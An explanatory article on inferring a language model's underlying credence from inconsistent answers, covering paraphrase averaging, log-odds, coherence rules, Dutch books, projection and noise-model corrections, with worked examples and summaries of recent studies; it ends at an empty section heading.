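# Estimating what a language model believes from inconsistent answers, without access to its internals

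## What it means to infer a belief from answers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. People ask such models for forecasts, diagnoses and advice, and they often want to know how confident a model is in its answer. If they ask it directly, the number it gives shifts with the wording of the question, and the model may go on to make choices that are inconsistent with that number. Belief estimation is the attempt to infer one underlying credence from many imperfect answers. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An evaluator also needs some estimate of a model's belief to tell a lie from a mistake, because a lie departs from what the speaker believes.

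### One proposition, five questions

One example is the proposition that a certain patient has chronic kidney disease. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models about such patients. The table adapts and extends their questions. Its answers are invented, and each is meant to come from a separate conversation.

| Question | Answer | Implied credence |
|---|---|---|
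| What is the probability that this patient has chronic kidney disease? | 30% | 0.30 |
| How probable is it that chronic kidney disease is present in this patient? | 40% | 0.40 |
| What is the probability that this patient does not have chronic kidney disease? | 80% | 0.20 |
| A bet gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. Accept it? | Decline | at most 1/3 |
| Missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient. Screen this one? | Screen | at least 1/3 |

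For a model with credence p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 1/3. Failing to screen has an expected loss of 2p and screening has an expected loss of 1 − p, so screening is also the better choice when p exceeds 1/3. In general, a payoff or loss ratio of r puts the threshold at 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The bet and the screening decision are therefore equivalent, but the imagined model decides them in opposite ways. A credence of exactly 1/3 would permit both decisions, but it matches none of the three stated numbers.

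A report is a probability or verdict that a model states in reply to a question, such as the 30%, 40% and 80% above. It may differ from the credence behind it. The wordings that drew 30% and 40% are paraphrases, because they keep both the meaning of the question and its form. The bet and the screening decision change the form, or framing, but not the proposition. A set of credences is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, which require the probabilities of a proposition and its negation to sum to 1. The reports of 30% and 80% break this rule because they sum to 110%.

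Statisticians often convert such numbers to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), to compare them. The steps from 3% to 10% and from 50% to 57% are both seven percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 3.6 and the second by only 1.3. On the log-odds scale, 50% is at 0, a proposition and its negation are equally far from 0 on opposite sides, and shifting or averaging values never gives a probability outside the range 0 to 1.

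Real models do give incoherent answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for forecasts, putting each question in a separate chat. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. Someone who bought a ticket on each outcome at those prices, with the winning ticket worth 1, would pay 1.23 and collect exactly 1. Such a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and a set of credences allows one exactly when it is incoherent. The same model gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% when the same threshold was worded as a death toll reaching "four figures". For almost every combination of model and coherence rule, the answers violated the rule in more than half of the scenarios.

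That rate probably overstates the inconsistency. Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation, however small, and they sampled answers with some randomness, so a model could break a rule just because its answers varied between runs. Some of their paraphrases also differ in meaning. In one pair, the first question is whether Nvidia's share price will close below $100 on some day in 2026, and the second is whether it will dip under $100 at least once. The price can dip below $100 during the day without closing there. Still, the gap between 35% and 88% is hard to explain as rounding.

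### What the observer can see

Many observers see only a model's text. They can ask the model for a probability, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) describe a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, from which one might infer a confidence of around 95%. But the count depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely words. If "Yes" has a probability of 75% and "No" 25% at temperature 1, halving the temperature raises "Yes" to 90% without changing the model. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at temperature 1, the usual value in training, and without excluding unlikely words. Even then, they see no established reason why the spread of answers should track a credence.

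Some developers also expose token probabilities, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word, so an observer doesn't have to count answers. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) calls this direct access to the model's internal beliefs. That seems too strong, because a credence applies to a proposition rather than a word. A model can affirm the Fincher claim with "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and an observer can add up the probabilities of those words. But Keeling and Street find no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Token probabilities also change when the question is reworded, so using them doesn't remove the inconsistency.

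Black-box methods use only a model's outputs. White-box methods require access to the model, because they use its weights or the numbers it computes as it processes text, called activations. A common white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier that uses activations to predict a property such as whether a statement is true.

Whatever access the observer has, the answers depend heavily on whether the questions share a conversation. A model processes everything earlier in the conversation, including its own answers, along with the new question. When Filbry and colleagues asked their questions in one dialogue, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma, a smaller Google model. They conclude that the models have learned the rules of probability but lack a persistent common representation to apply them to. However, asking the questions together makes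 a credence harder to measure. If the model's earlier answer of 35% is in the conversation, it can produce 65% for the negation by subtraction, and the 65% is then evidence about its arithmetic rather than its credence about Taiwan. Disagreement between separate conversations doesn't prove that there is no common representation either, because noisy readings of one stable credence would also break the rules.

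Earlier text in a conversation can also raise or lower the confidence a model reports. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, so the ratings should have summed to 100%. The sums ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when the conversation attributed the answer to the user, and from roughly 198% to 315% when it attributed the answer to the model.

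Asking each question in a separate conversation removes these effects. This is easy with a language model, which, unlike a person, starts each new conversation in the same state unless a memory feature carries text across. But models that reason before answering write different reasoning each time, and the reasoning changes the answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five passages of reasoning about each case and then answer five times from each passage. About half of the variation in answers on a given case was associated with which passage the model answered from. An average over separate conversations therefore describes the model across many passages of reasoning, and it may differ from the credence the model reaches by the end of any one of them.

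### Two views of what the estimate is about

Philosophers disagree about what would make such an estimate correct. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view requires no particular internal structure, and Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures can qualify, conscious or not. Smolin and Wilder start from a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that adds rationality. In this version, the right beliefs and desires to ascribe are those that would lead a rational agent to act closely enough to how the system acts. The credence about the kidney patient is then the number that best predicts all five answers, and Smolin and Wilder fit such a number statistically.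 The fit need not be exact, since people also give inconsistent answers and we still take them to have beliefs.

On the representational view, a belief is an internal state that tracks truth and that the system uses. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe it as a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag to determine its output. They grant that decision theorists have long reconstructed human beliefs from choices alone, but question whether the method carries over to language models. An experimenter can pay a person who reports a credence x in a proposition 1 − (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If the person's real credence is p, the expected payment is highest at x = p, which gives them a reason to report honestly. A language model cannot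 receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it.

Herrmann and Levinstein also argued that the behaviour of language models is too limited to support inferring beliefs from it. That argument is weaker now that researchers build systems on these models that write code and design experiments. The point about payment remains more convincing, because a bet on a kidney diagnosis for imaginary points gives a model no evident reason to answer as it would if something were at stake.

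If one number predicts a model's reports and choices well, an interpretationist would say that we have found the belief, while a representationalist would take the result only as a reason to suspect that one exists. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) accordingly examines internal representations and dispositions to act separately. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean a real state that helps produce the answers, and they judge the evidence for such states inconclusive.

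### Four standards, and what answers can test

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires that the values read from the representation be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence requires that these values obey the rules of probability, stay consistent when a statement is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "A and B". Uniformity requires that the model encode truth in the same way across subjects, so that a method developed on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Use requires that the representation help determine the model's output.

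An observer who has only a model's answers can directly test the accuracy and coherence of those answers. Testing accuracy requires a list of settled facts. Testing coherence requires only more questions, so it works even where nobody knows the truth. For example, no one can say whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for even and odd must still sum to 1. Uniformity concerns the model's internal encoding, which answers do not reveal. The closest behavioural test is whether a rule that links credence to choice in one subject also predicts choices in another. To test use, a researcher must alter the supposed representation of truth and check whether the answers get worse in the way a false belief would make them worse. Without access to the internals, an observer can establish that reports and choices move together, but not that a single internal state drives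 both.

Passing the tests of accuracy and coherence would not be enough to show that a model tracks truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties, such as being a claim most Westerners believe, can pass the same tests. A model that tracked common opinion might give much the same answers as one that tracked truth, except on questions where common opinion is wrong.

### Accuracy, calibration, consistency and sincerity

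Four properties of a model's answers are easy to run together, and a model can have any of them without the rest.

| Property | Meaning | A model with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Verdicts match the facts | Picks the right side nine times in ten, then attaches a random confidence between 51% and 99% |
| Calibration | About 80% of the propositions rated at 80% are true, and likewise for other numbers | Answers 40% to everything on a list where 40% of the propositions are true, and would answer 40% to their negations too, whatever its credences |
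| Consistency | Answers fit together across paraphrases, negations and framings | Plays a flat-earther without a slip, at 99% confidence in every wording |
| Sincerity | Reports match credences | Has mistaken, overconfident credences that change with the wording, and reports each one faithfully |

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 69.3% correctly and GPT-5.2-XHigh 65.3%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for Claude and 39.5 for GPT.

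Calibration doesn't prove sincerity either. Keeling and Street cite a remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Sincere beliefs can also be incoherent. Yamin and colleagues note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) that a decision maker can "truthfully" hold beliefs that do not form a valid probability distribution. A model may also give an answer without presenting it as its belief. Zheng, Cao and colleagues recall in *Assertion and Belief* (2026) that a speaker who asserts a sentence vouches for believing it, while one who reads it aloud does not.

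An observer needs to know the facts to check a model's accuracy or calibration, but needs only more of its answers to check consistency. Sincerity is harder to check, because the observer would have to compare what the model reports with its actual credence, which is what the observer is trying to estimate.

### Different hidden states, same answers

Before estimating a credence, an observer should check whether it is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the kind available would determine it uniquely, given the stated assumptions. A lack of identifiability is worse than a shortage of data because more data of the same kind cannot fix it. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which a model secretly picks a target and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the model switched from a dolphin to a blue whale, its answers that the animal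 is a mammal and lives in the sea would be true throughout. Those answers cannot reveal the switch, though a question about size might.

Some ambiguities remain however many questions of the same kind we ask. Suppose one model has a credence of 0.25 that the patient has kidney disease and weighs gains and losses equally, while another has a credence of 0.40 but counts every lost point double. Suppose we offer each model a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. The first model accepts when 0.25r exceeds 0.75, so r must exceed 3. The second accepts when 0.40r exceeds 2 × 0.60, so r must again exceed 3. The two models give the same answer to every bet of this form, so we cannot distinguish them by offering more such bets.

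A new kind of question, such as a bet against the disease, can distinguish the two models. The model at 0.25 would accept any gain above a third of a point, while the model at 0.40 would require more than one and a third points. Asking each model for its probability would also distinguish them, if the reports are sincere. Smolin and Wilder make a similar assumption when they estimate a model's hidden credence. They allow the stated probability to be noisy but assume that it equals the credence on average. If a model shaded all its reports in one direction, their estimate would be biased in the same direction.

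## Averaging answers over many wordings

One way to handle inconsistent answers is to ask the same question in many wordings and average the reports. How well this works depends on what makes the answers differ. Let L be the model's credence in log-odds. Each report, also in log-odds, is then

reported log-odds = L + effect of the wording + sampling noise

Sampling noise is the variation between repeated answers to the same wording. A wording's effect is how much it raises or lowers the report on average. Part of this effect, b, may be common to every wording in the set. We treat the rest as a random deviation that differs between wordings and averages zero.

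### Which errors shrink

Suppose an observer uses W wordings and asks each one K times, always in a new conversation. The average report equals L + b plus a random error with variance

(variance between wordings)/W + (variance of sampling noise)/(W × K)

Sampling the same wordings more times shrinks only the second term, while adding more wordings shrinks both. The shift b isn't in the formula, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The table shows what an observer gets from 100 questions if the standard deviation is 0.45 across wordings and 0.30 across repeated samples.

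| Wordings | Samples of each | Standard error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

An observer who used only one wording might not notice the problem, because the 100 answers would differ only through sampling noise. The observer would estimate a standard error of 0.03, when the real one is 15 times larger. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, describes the same problem in AI benchmarks. As the data grow, confidence intervals that ignore the choice of prompt and grading model get narrower and miss the right value more often.

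A model's answers usually vary more when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same wording with pairs of answers to different wordings. In 11 of 12 settings, one answer was right and the other wrong more often when the wordings differed. For the small model Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this happened in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. Stronger models vary less across paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the rate of mismatched answers ranged from 17.7% for a very small Qwen model to about 3% for GPT-4.1.

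Messing found much smaller effects. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the prompt's wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in a model's estimated score. But that score averages many questions, so the effects of a wording that helps on some and hurts on others largely cancel out. Wording effects don't cancel this way in an estimate of a single credence, which isn't averaged across questions.

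### A worked example

Suppose a model answers five wordings of a question with probabilities of 0.60, 0.70, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.55. In log-odds these are 0.41, 0.85, 0.62, 1.39 and 0.20. Their average is 0.69, which converts back to a probability of 0.67. Their standard deviation is 0.46, and dividing it by the square root of five gives a standard error of about 0.20. The range within one standard error of the average converts to probabilities from 0.62 to 0.71.

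With one sample per wording, we can't tell how much of the spread in answers comes from the wordings and how much from sampling noise. The standard error covers both, but finding out which is larger requires sampling some wordings more than once. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured the two separately, with ten repeats of one prompt and 30 variants of it.

Now suppose the model tends to say yes, which adds 0.4 to the log-odds of every report. Its credence is then 0.29 in log-odds, or a probability of 0.57, while the average report still corresponds to a probability of 0.67. With 500 wordings, the standard error would fall to 0.02, and the observer would be very confident in an estimate that is too high.

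Paraphrases can share a shift for less obvious reasons. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original questions correctly but only 89.7% of the paraphrased ones, and other models showed similar drops. Random deviations around the original wording would have raised accuracy about as often as they lowered it. The models may have seen the original questions in training, or the paraphrasing may have damaged some of them. Either way, adding more paraphrases from the same source would not return the average to the original figure.

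### Cancelling a shift with negations and swapped options

A tendency to say yes raises the reports for both a proposition and its negation, so asking about both exposes it. In the example, the model's credence in the negation is −0.29 in log-odds, but the tendency raises the average report to 0.11, or 53%. Added to the 67% for the proposition, that makes about 120%, when the two should sum to 100%. Half the difference between the two averages in log-odds is (0.69 − 0.11)/2 = 0.29, the model's credence in the proposition. Half their sum is 0.40, the size of the tendency.

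The cancellation is exact only if the tendency is equally strong in both kinds of question. It works just as well for a model that tends to say no. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts. A consistent model would say yes to exactly one of "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so its two rates of "yes" should sum to 100%. In English, they sum to 98% for GPT-4o and to between 120% and 130% for the other four models, an excess of "yes". Braun nevertheless concluded that, in English, the models favour "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. That conclusion came from comparing "no" answers to the second question, which endorse "valid", with "void" answers to a neutral question. Braun tried only one phrasing of each kind, however, so the excess might just reflect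 trouble with the word "disagree".

Models may also favour an option because of its position in a list. If being listed first adds c to an option's log-odds, listing the proposition first gives L + c, listing it second gives L − c, and the average is L. Braun always put the same option first in the neutral question. GPT-4o chose that option 63% of the time but agreed with it only 42% of the time when asked directly. Without results for the reverse order, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to position.

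Neither method removes a shift that depends on what the proposition says, however it is worded. If a model plays down every illness, it reports a lower probability than it believes that a patient has kidney disease, and a higher probability that the patient doesn't. A model with a lower credence would answer the same way. Even after averaging removes the noise, the averages for related propositions may still break the rules of probability.

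### Averaging over question forms

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, applied this kind of averaging to moral choices. They gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. They asked about each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the actions in both orders. For each form, they sampled five or ten answers, each in a new conversation, and calculated the share that chose each action. The average of an action's six shares is its "marginal action likelihood", the probability that the model chooses it when the form of the question is picked at random. In one scenario, a basketball player can play fairly or fake a foul to win a free throw, and at least seven models chose the fake foul with a probability of 75% or more.

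A model can average 50% by choosing each action half the time in every form, or by always choosing one action in three of the six forms and always the other in the remaining three. Scherrer and colleagues therefore measured the uncertainty within each form separately from the disagreement between forms. They found both patterns among the smallest models, even in scenarios with an obvious right answer. Three old OpenAI models had little uncertainty within each form but changed their choice with the template or the order of the options. Small models from Google and the BigScience project were similarly uncertain in every form. Only this second pattern looks like a stable credence near one half, though the average would look similar for both groups.

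The result also depends on how much weight each form gets. If three forms give 90% and three give 30%, equal weights produce an average of 60%, while doubling the weight of the first three produces 70%. Scherrer and colleagues weighted the templates equally but acknowledge that there is no natural distribution over question forms and that the analyst has to choose one.

They also averaged probabilities rather than log-odds. This avoids infinite values, which log-odds take when a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten. The two averages can differ considerably near the extremes. For reports of 50% and 99%, the mean probability is about 75%, but the mean log-odds corresponds to 91%. The mean probability is right for predicting what a model will answer when a random user words the question. The mean log-odds is the better estimate of L if wordings shift reports by steps in log-odds,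 though a single report of 99.9% affects it greatly.

### Turning rephrasings into a confidence

*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) gave an early theoretical account of why answers to rephrased questions might reveal a model's confidence. In the experiments, models answered multiple-choice questions by always outputting the most probable word, so repeating one wording would give the same answer every time. Yang and colleagues asked each question in ten rephrased versions and estimated the model's confidence as the share of versions that produced the most common answer. To rephrase the questions, they tried replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, rebuilding the question altogether, and adding detail to make it longer.

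In the theory, if answer A leads its closest rival by z in log-odds inside the model, its token probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The model outputs A whenever the lead is positive. Each rephrasing adds some noise to the lead, sometimes enough to reverse it. If the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails) with mean 0 and scale 1, the lead stays positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is the token probability that the observer couldn't see. For example, with a lead of 0.69, the model outputs A in two thirds of the rephrasings, matching A's token probability of two thirds.

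The result depends on the assumed scale of the noise. If more drastic rephrasings raise the scale to 2, the same lead produces A only 59% of the time. With a scale of 0.5, it produces A 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues derive a similar result for models that sample their answers at random: more noise pulls the estimate towards 50%. They found that the noise for Mistral-7B was roughly logistic, but they also adjusted how varied the rephrasings were to balance accuracy and calibration, which an observer without an answer key could not do. Assuming that the noise has mean 0 also rules out a shift shared by all the rephrasings.

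The method improved calibration but made the answers less accurate. When every answer from Mistral-7B to a set of hard school science questions was treated as certain, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26 percentage points. Rewording the questions with synonyms reduced the gap to 12 points, but accuracy fell from 74% to 62%. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings lost the question's meaning. They tested only Mistral-7B and two Llama-2 models, which are far weaker than current models.

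### Paraphrases compared with changes of context

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, kept each question's wording the same but put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added a remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They sampled 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, and measured how far the two distributions of answers differed. A small difference gives a high score for cross-contextual consistency, or C3.

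They compared C3 with the model's stated confidence, with agreement among repeated answers to one prompt, and with agreement across paraphrases. The table shows the chance, over 16 models, that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.50.

| Test | Stated confidence | Resampling | Paraphrasing | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
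| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Paraphrasing did slightly worse than plain resampling on all six tests, even though rewording changes answers more. Wu and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that alter the meaning, because a different answer to a different question is not evidence of the model's confidence in its original answer. Their added sentences seem to avoid this problem, at least on average, since on the statistics questions they did not systematically change the number of correct answers across 26 models.

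The table measures how well each score predicts correctness, not how well it estimates a credence. Wu and colleagues found many statistics questions on which models gave the same wrong answer in every context. Such answers count against C3 in the table, but they may well reflect firm, mistaken beliefs. C3 is also not itself a credence, since a model that chooses one answer only 60% of the time, both with and without the added sentences, gets a perfect score. C3 is more useful for checking whether an average is stable than for replacing it.

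### When repeated answers look certain

Resampling has another weakness when a model is very consistent. A model that gives the right answer 98% of the time has a better than even chance of giving it 30 times in a row, so 30 identical answers do little to distinguish a frequency of 98% from one of 99.99%, even though their log-odds are very different (3.9 and 9.2).

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when told that its peers agreed on Palis.

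Xu and colleagues call this interference mild and conclude that repeated answers measure confidence only superficially. But testimony is evidence, unlike a neutral sentence or a paraphrase. If someone is 95% confident in Viana and three independent witnesses name Palis, each four times as likely to do so if Palis is correct, the odds for Viana shrink from 19 to 1 by a factor of 64, and confidence falls to 23%. A model that changes its answer may therefore have held a belief beforehand, but the change shows that unanimous answers can hide large differences in how easily contrary evidence would change them.

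Related questions reveal some of those differences. For each fact, Xu and colleagues wrote about eight questions on neighbouring facts and measured how often the model got each one right. Their neighbour-consistency score multiplies the success rate on the main question by the geometric mean of the rates on its neighbours. If the model always answers the main question and seven neighbours correctly but the eighth only 10% of the time, the score is 0.75. They then had simulated peers dispute only the facts that the model had answered with perfect or near-perfect consistency. Accuracy fell by 17.6% for the third of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8% for the third with the lowest. The gap was similar in the three other models they tested. However, the score requires an answer key for every neighbour, so it can't be used on unsettled questions. It also measures knowledge of a subject,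 which is different from credence in one claim about it.

### Answers that build on earlier answers

All the averages so far assume separate conversations. *From Drift to Coherence* instead has a model answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single sequence, so that each answer depends on the earlier ones. The aim is to test the martingale property, a rule of rational belief. It requires a person's current credence to equal the credence they expect to have later, on average. Someone who is 60% sure today but expects to be 80% sure tomorrow, without expecting any particular news, should already be 80% sure.

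Llama-3.1-8B's answers broke this rule at first. On a commonsense question, its average probabilities for the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers removed most of the drift by adding five "seed" answers from ordinary separate queries to the prompt.

A number that has settled can still be a poor estimate. Without seeds, the sequences led to the right answer on only 50% of commonsense questions, compared with 78% for a direct query. Five seeds raised accuracy to 78%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the direct query. On a small version of MMLU, five seeds instead reduced the gap from 25 points to 13.

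The 50 answers in one sequence are not 50 independent measurements, because the model sees its earlier answers. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball, and we repeatedly draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles down and obeys the martingale property throughout, but it may settle near 10% in one run and 90% in the next, depending on the early draws. A model that partly copies its earlier answers could behave the same way, so agreement within a sequence might only reflect copying. *From Drift to Coherence* allows for this by averaging over many independent sequences.

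The standard error from the worked example applies to those whole sequences, not to the individual answers in them. The drift measurements also rely on exact token probabilities for each option. An observer who sees only text would have to run many sequences and count the answers at each position, which would add sampling noise to the measured drift.

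## Correcting answers with the rules of probability and logic

Suppose a model's reports, averaged over many wordings, are 70% for a proposition A and 45% for its negation. They sum to 115%, so they can't both match a coherent set of credences, and more averaging won't help. The observer can use the rules of probability to correct the reports in two ways. One is to change them as little as possible until they obey the rules. The other is to describe how credences turn into distorted reports, then work backwards from the reports to the credences.

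### Moving the reports as little as possible

Mathematicians call the smallest repair a projection, and they usually measure its size by the sum of squared changes. A coherent pair has the form p and 1 − p, so the observer looks for the p that minimises

(p − 0.70)² + ((1 − p) − 0.45)²

A report of 0.45 for the negation implies a credence of 0.55 in A. The minimum lies halfway between 0.70 and 0.55, at p = 0.625, so both reports fall by 0.075, to 0.625 and 0.375. Taking the midpoint in log-odds instead gives 0.628, and this is the same calculation as the earlier correction for a model that tends to say yes. Projecting this pair therefore amounts to assuming that the model overstated both propositions equally.

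If the observer trusts one report more, that report should move less. The natural choice is to weight each report by one over the square of its standard error. If the standard error is 0.05 for the 70% and 0.10 for the 45%, the first report gets four times the weight, and the estimate becomes (4 × 0.70 + (1 − 0.45))/5 = 0.67. The trusted report moves by 0.03 and the other by 0.12. An observer who trusts the first report completely replaces the second with 0.30. But standard errors cover only random variation, so the observer can't use them to tell which report has the larger systematic error.

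With more propositions, the observer has to repair all the reports together. Suppose a model gives each of three propositions a probability of 50% and says that no two of them can both be true. Any two of these propositions pass every check, because two exclusive events can each have a probability of 50%, but all three together fail because their probabilities sum to 150%. To repair the reports jointly, the observer assigns a probability to each of the eight possible combinations of true and false, then adjusts these probabilities until the credences they imply are as close as possible to the reports.

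*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) similarly measures coherence over a whole set of forecasts. Its score is the largest Dutch book, the most profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at prices equal to the model's probabilities. Incoherence was common and often large, and models differed more in coherence than in accuracy.

If the credences behind the reports are coherent, an unweighted projection never increases the total squared distance from them. Any mixture of two coherent sets of credences is also coherent, so the coherent sets form a convex region, and moving from outside a convex region to its nearest point brings us closer to every point inside it. But a single report can still get worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a forecaster who reports a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote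 and a 50% chance of a win by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more probable, and projection sets both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the right values were 50% and 40%. But if they were 40% and 30%, projection makes the first forecast wrong, even though the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025.

Yuan and colleagues tested several ways to repair inconsistent forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. They added related questions to each original one and compared the repairs by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Projection removed every inconsistency but improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%. Averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6% and removed roughly half of the inconsistency without imposing any rule, presumably because much of that inconsistency was noise. The largest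 improvement, 9.3%, came from a small language model that they trained to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%.

Reasoning can thus help determine which of two conflicting reports deserves more trust. However, Yuan and colleagues trained their model partly on how events turned out, so when GPT-5.1's belief was wrong, a good correction by their standard would move the estimate away from that belief.

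### Working backwards from a model of the noise

Projection requires no account of why the reports are wrong. Psychologists have developed one for people, who also give incoherent probabilities. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that a person estimates the probability of A by counting the remembered episodes in which A happened, but misreads each episode with probability d. If A happened in a share p of the episodes, the person counts most of those correctly and adds a few of the others by mistake:

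expected report = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

The misreadings are random, but they systematically pull the average report towards 50%. With d = 0.10, a credence of 0.90 produces an average report of 0.82, and a credence of 0.10 produces 0.18. Averaging more reports doesn't remove this pull. The formula doesn't require a memory of episodes, so we can use it for any model whose reports shrink towards 50% in this way.

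The most obvious coherence check can't detect the distortion. The expected reports for A and its negation sum to

(1 − 2d)p + d + (1 − 2d)(1 − p) + d = 1

whatever d is, because one report rises by as much as the other falls. A check with unequal numbers of added and subtracted reports does detect it. Since A happens either with B or without it, P(A) − P(A and B) − P(A and not B) should be zero. In the expected reports, the terms in (1 − 2d) cancel, while d appears once with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, which leaves −d. The observer can then recover each credence from

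p = (report − d)/(1 − 2d)

The table applies both repairs to a model with d = 0.10.

| Proposition | Credence | Average report | After projection | After inverting the noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.613 | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.227 | 0.20 |
| A and not B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.387 | 0.40 |

The reports give 0.58 − 0.26 − 0.42 = −0.10, so the observer recovers the right d and the right credences. Projection spreads the discrepancy of 0.10 equally over the three reports, which gives a different coherent set and lowers the report for "A and not B" too much. However, the inversion magnifies sampling error, because it divides any error in a report by 1 − 2d. The error grows by a quarter at d = 0.10 and fivefold at d = 0.40. At d = 0.50, every report averages 50% and the credence can't be recovered.

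The inversion also assumes that d is the same for every question. If d is instead 0.05 for A but 0.15 for the two longer questions, the average reports become 0.59, 0.29 and 0.43, from which the observer infers a d of 0.13 and credences of 0.622, 0.216 and 0.405. These credences are wrong but coherent. Their coherence is no evidence that the assumption holds, because the observer chooses d to make them coherent whatever the reports are.

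The check on negations can test that assumption, because if the reports share one d, those for a proposition and its negation should sum to 1 on average. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) applied the check to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities rather than text, using 160 items that each had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. A single d of 0.14 would explain that total, but not the sum for a label and its negation, which averaged 1.054 instead of 1. The probabilities for the negated statements averaged about 0.67, almost exactly what coherence requires, so nearly all the distortion was in those for the plain statements.

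The open model Qwen3.8-27B had a different problem. When Li and colleagues used its token probabilities for "yes" and "no", the probabilities of a statement and its negation summed to 0.74 on average instead of 1, and the model rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write its probabilities as numbers, the average sum was 1.05. An observer would therefore have to estimate the distortion separately for each way of obtaining a probability, and probably for each form of question.

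### The identities applied to language models

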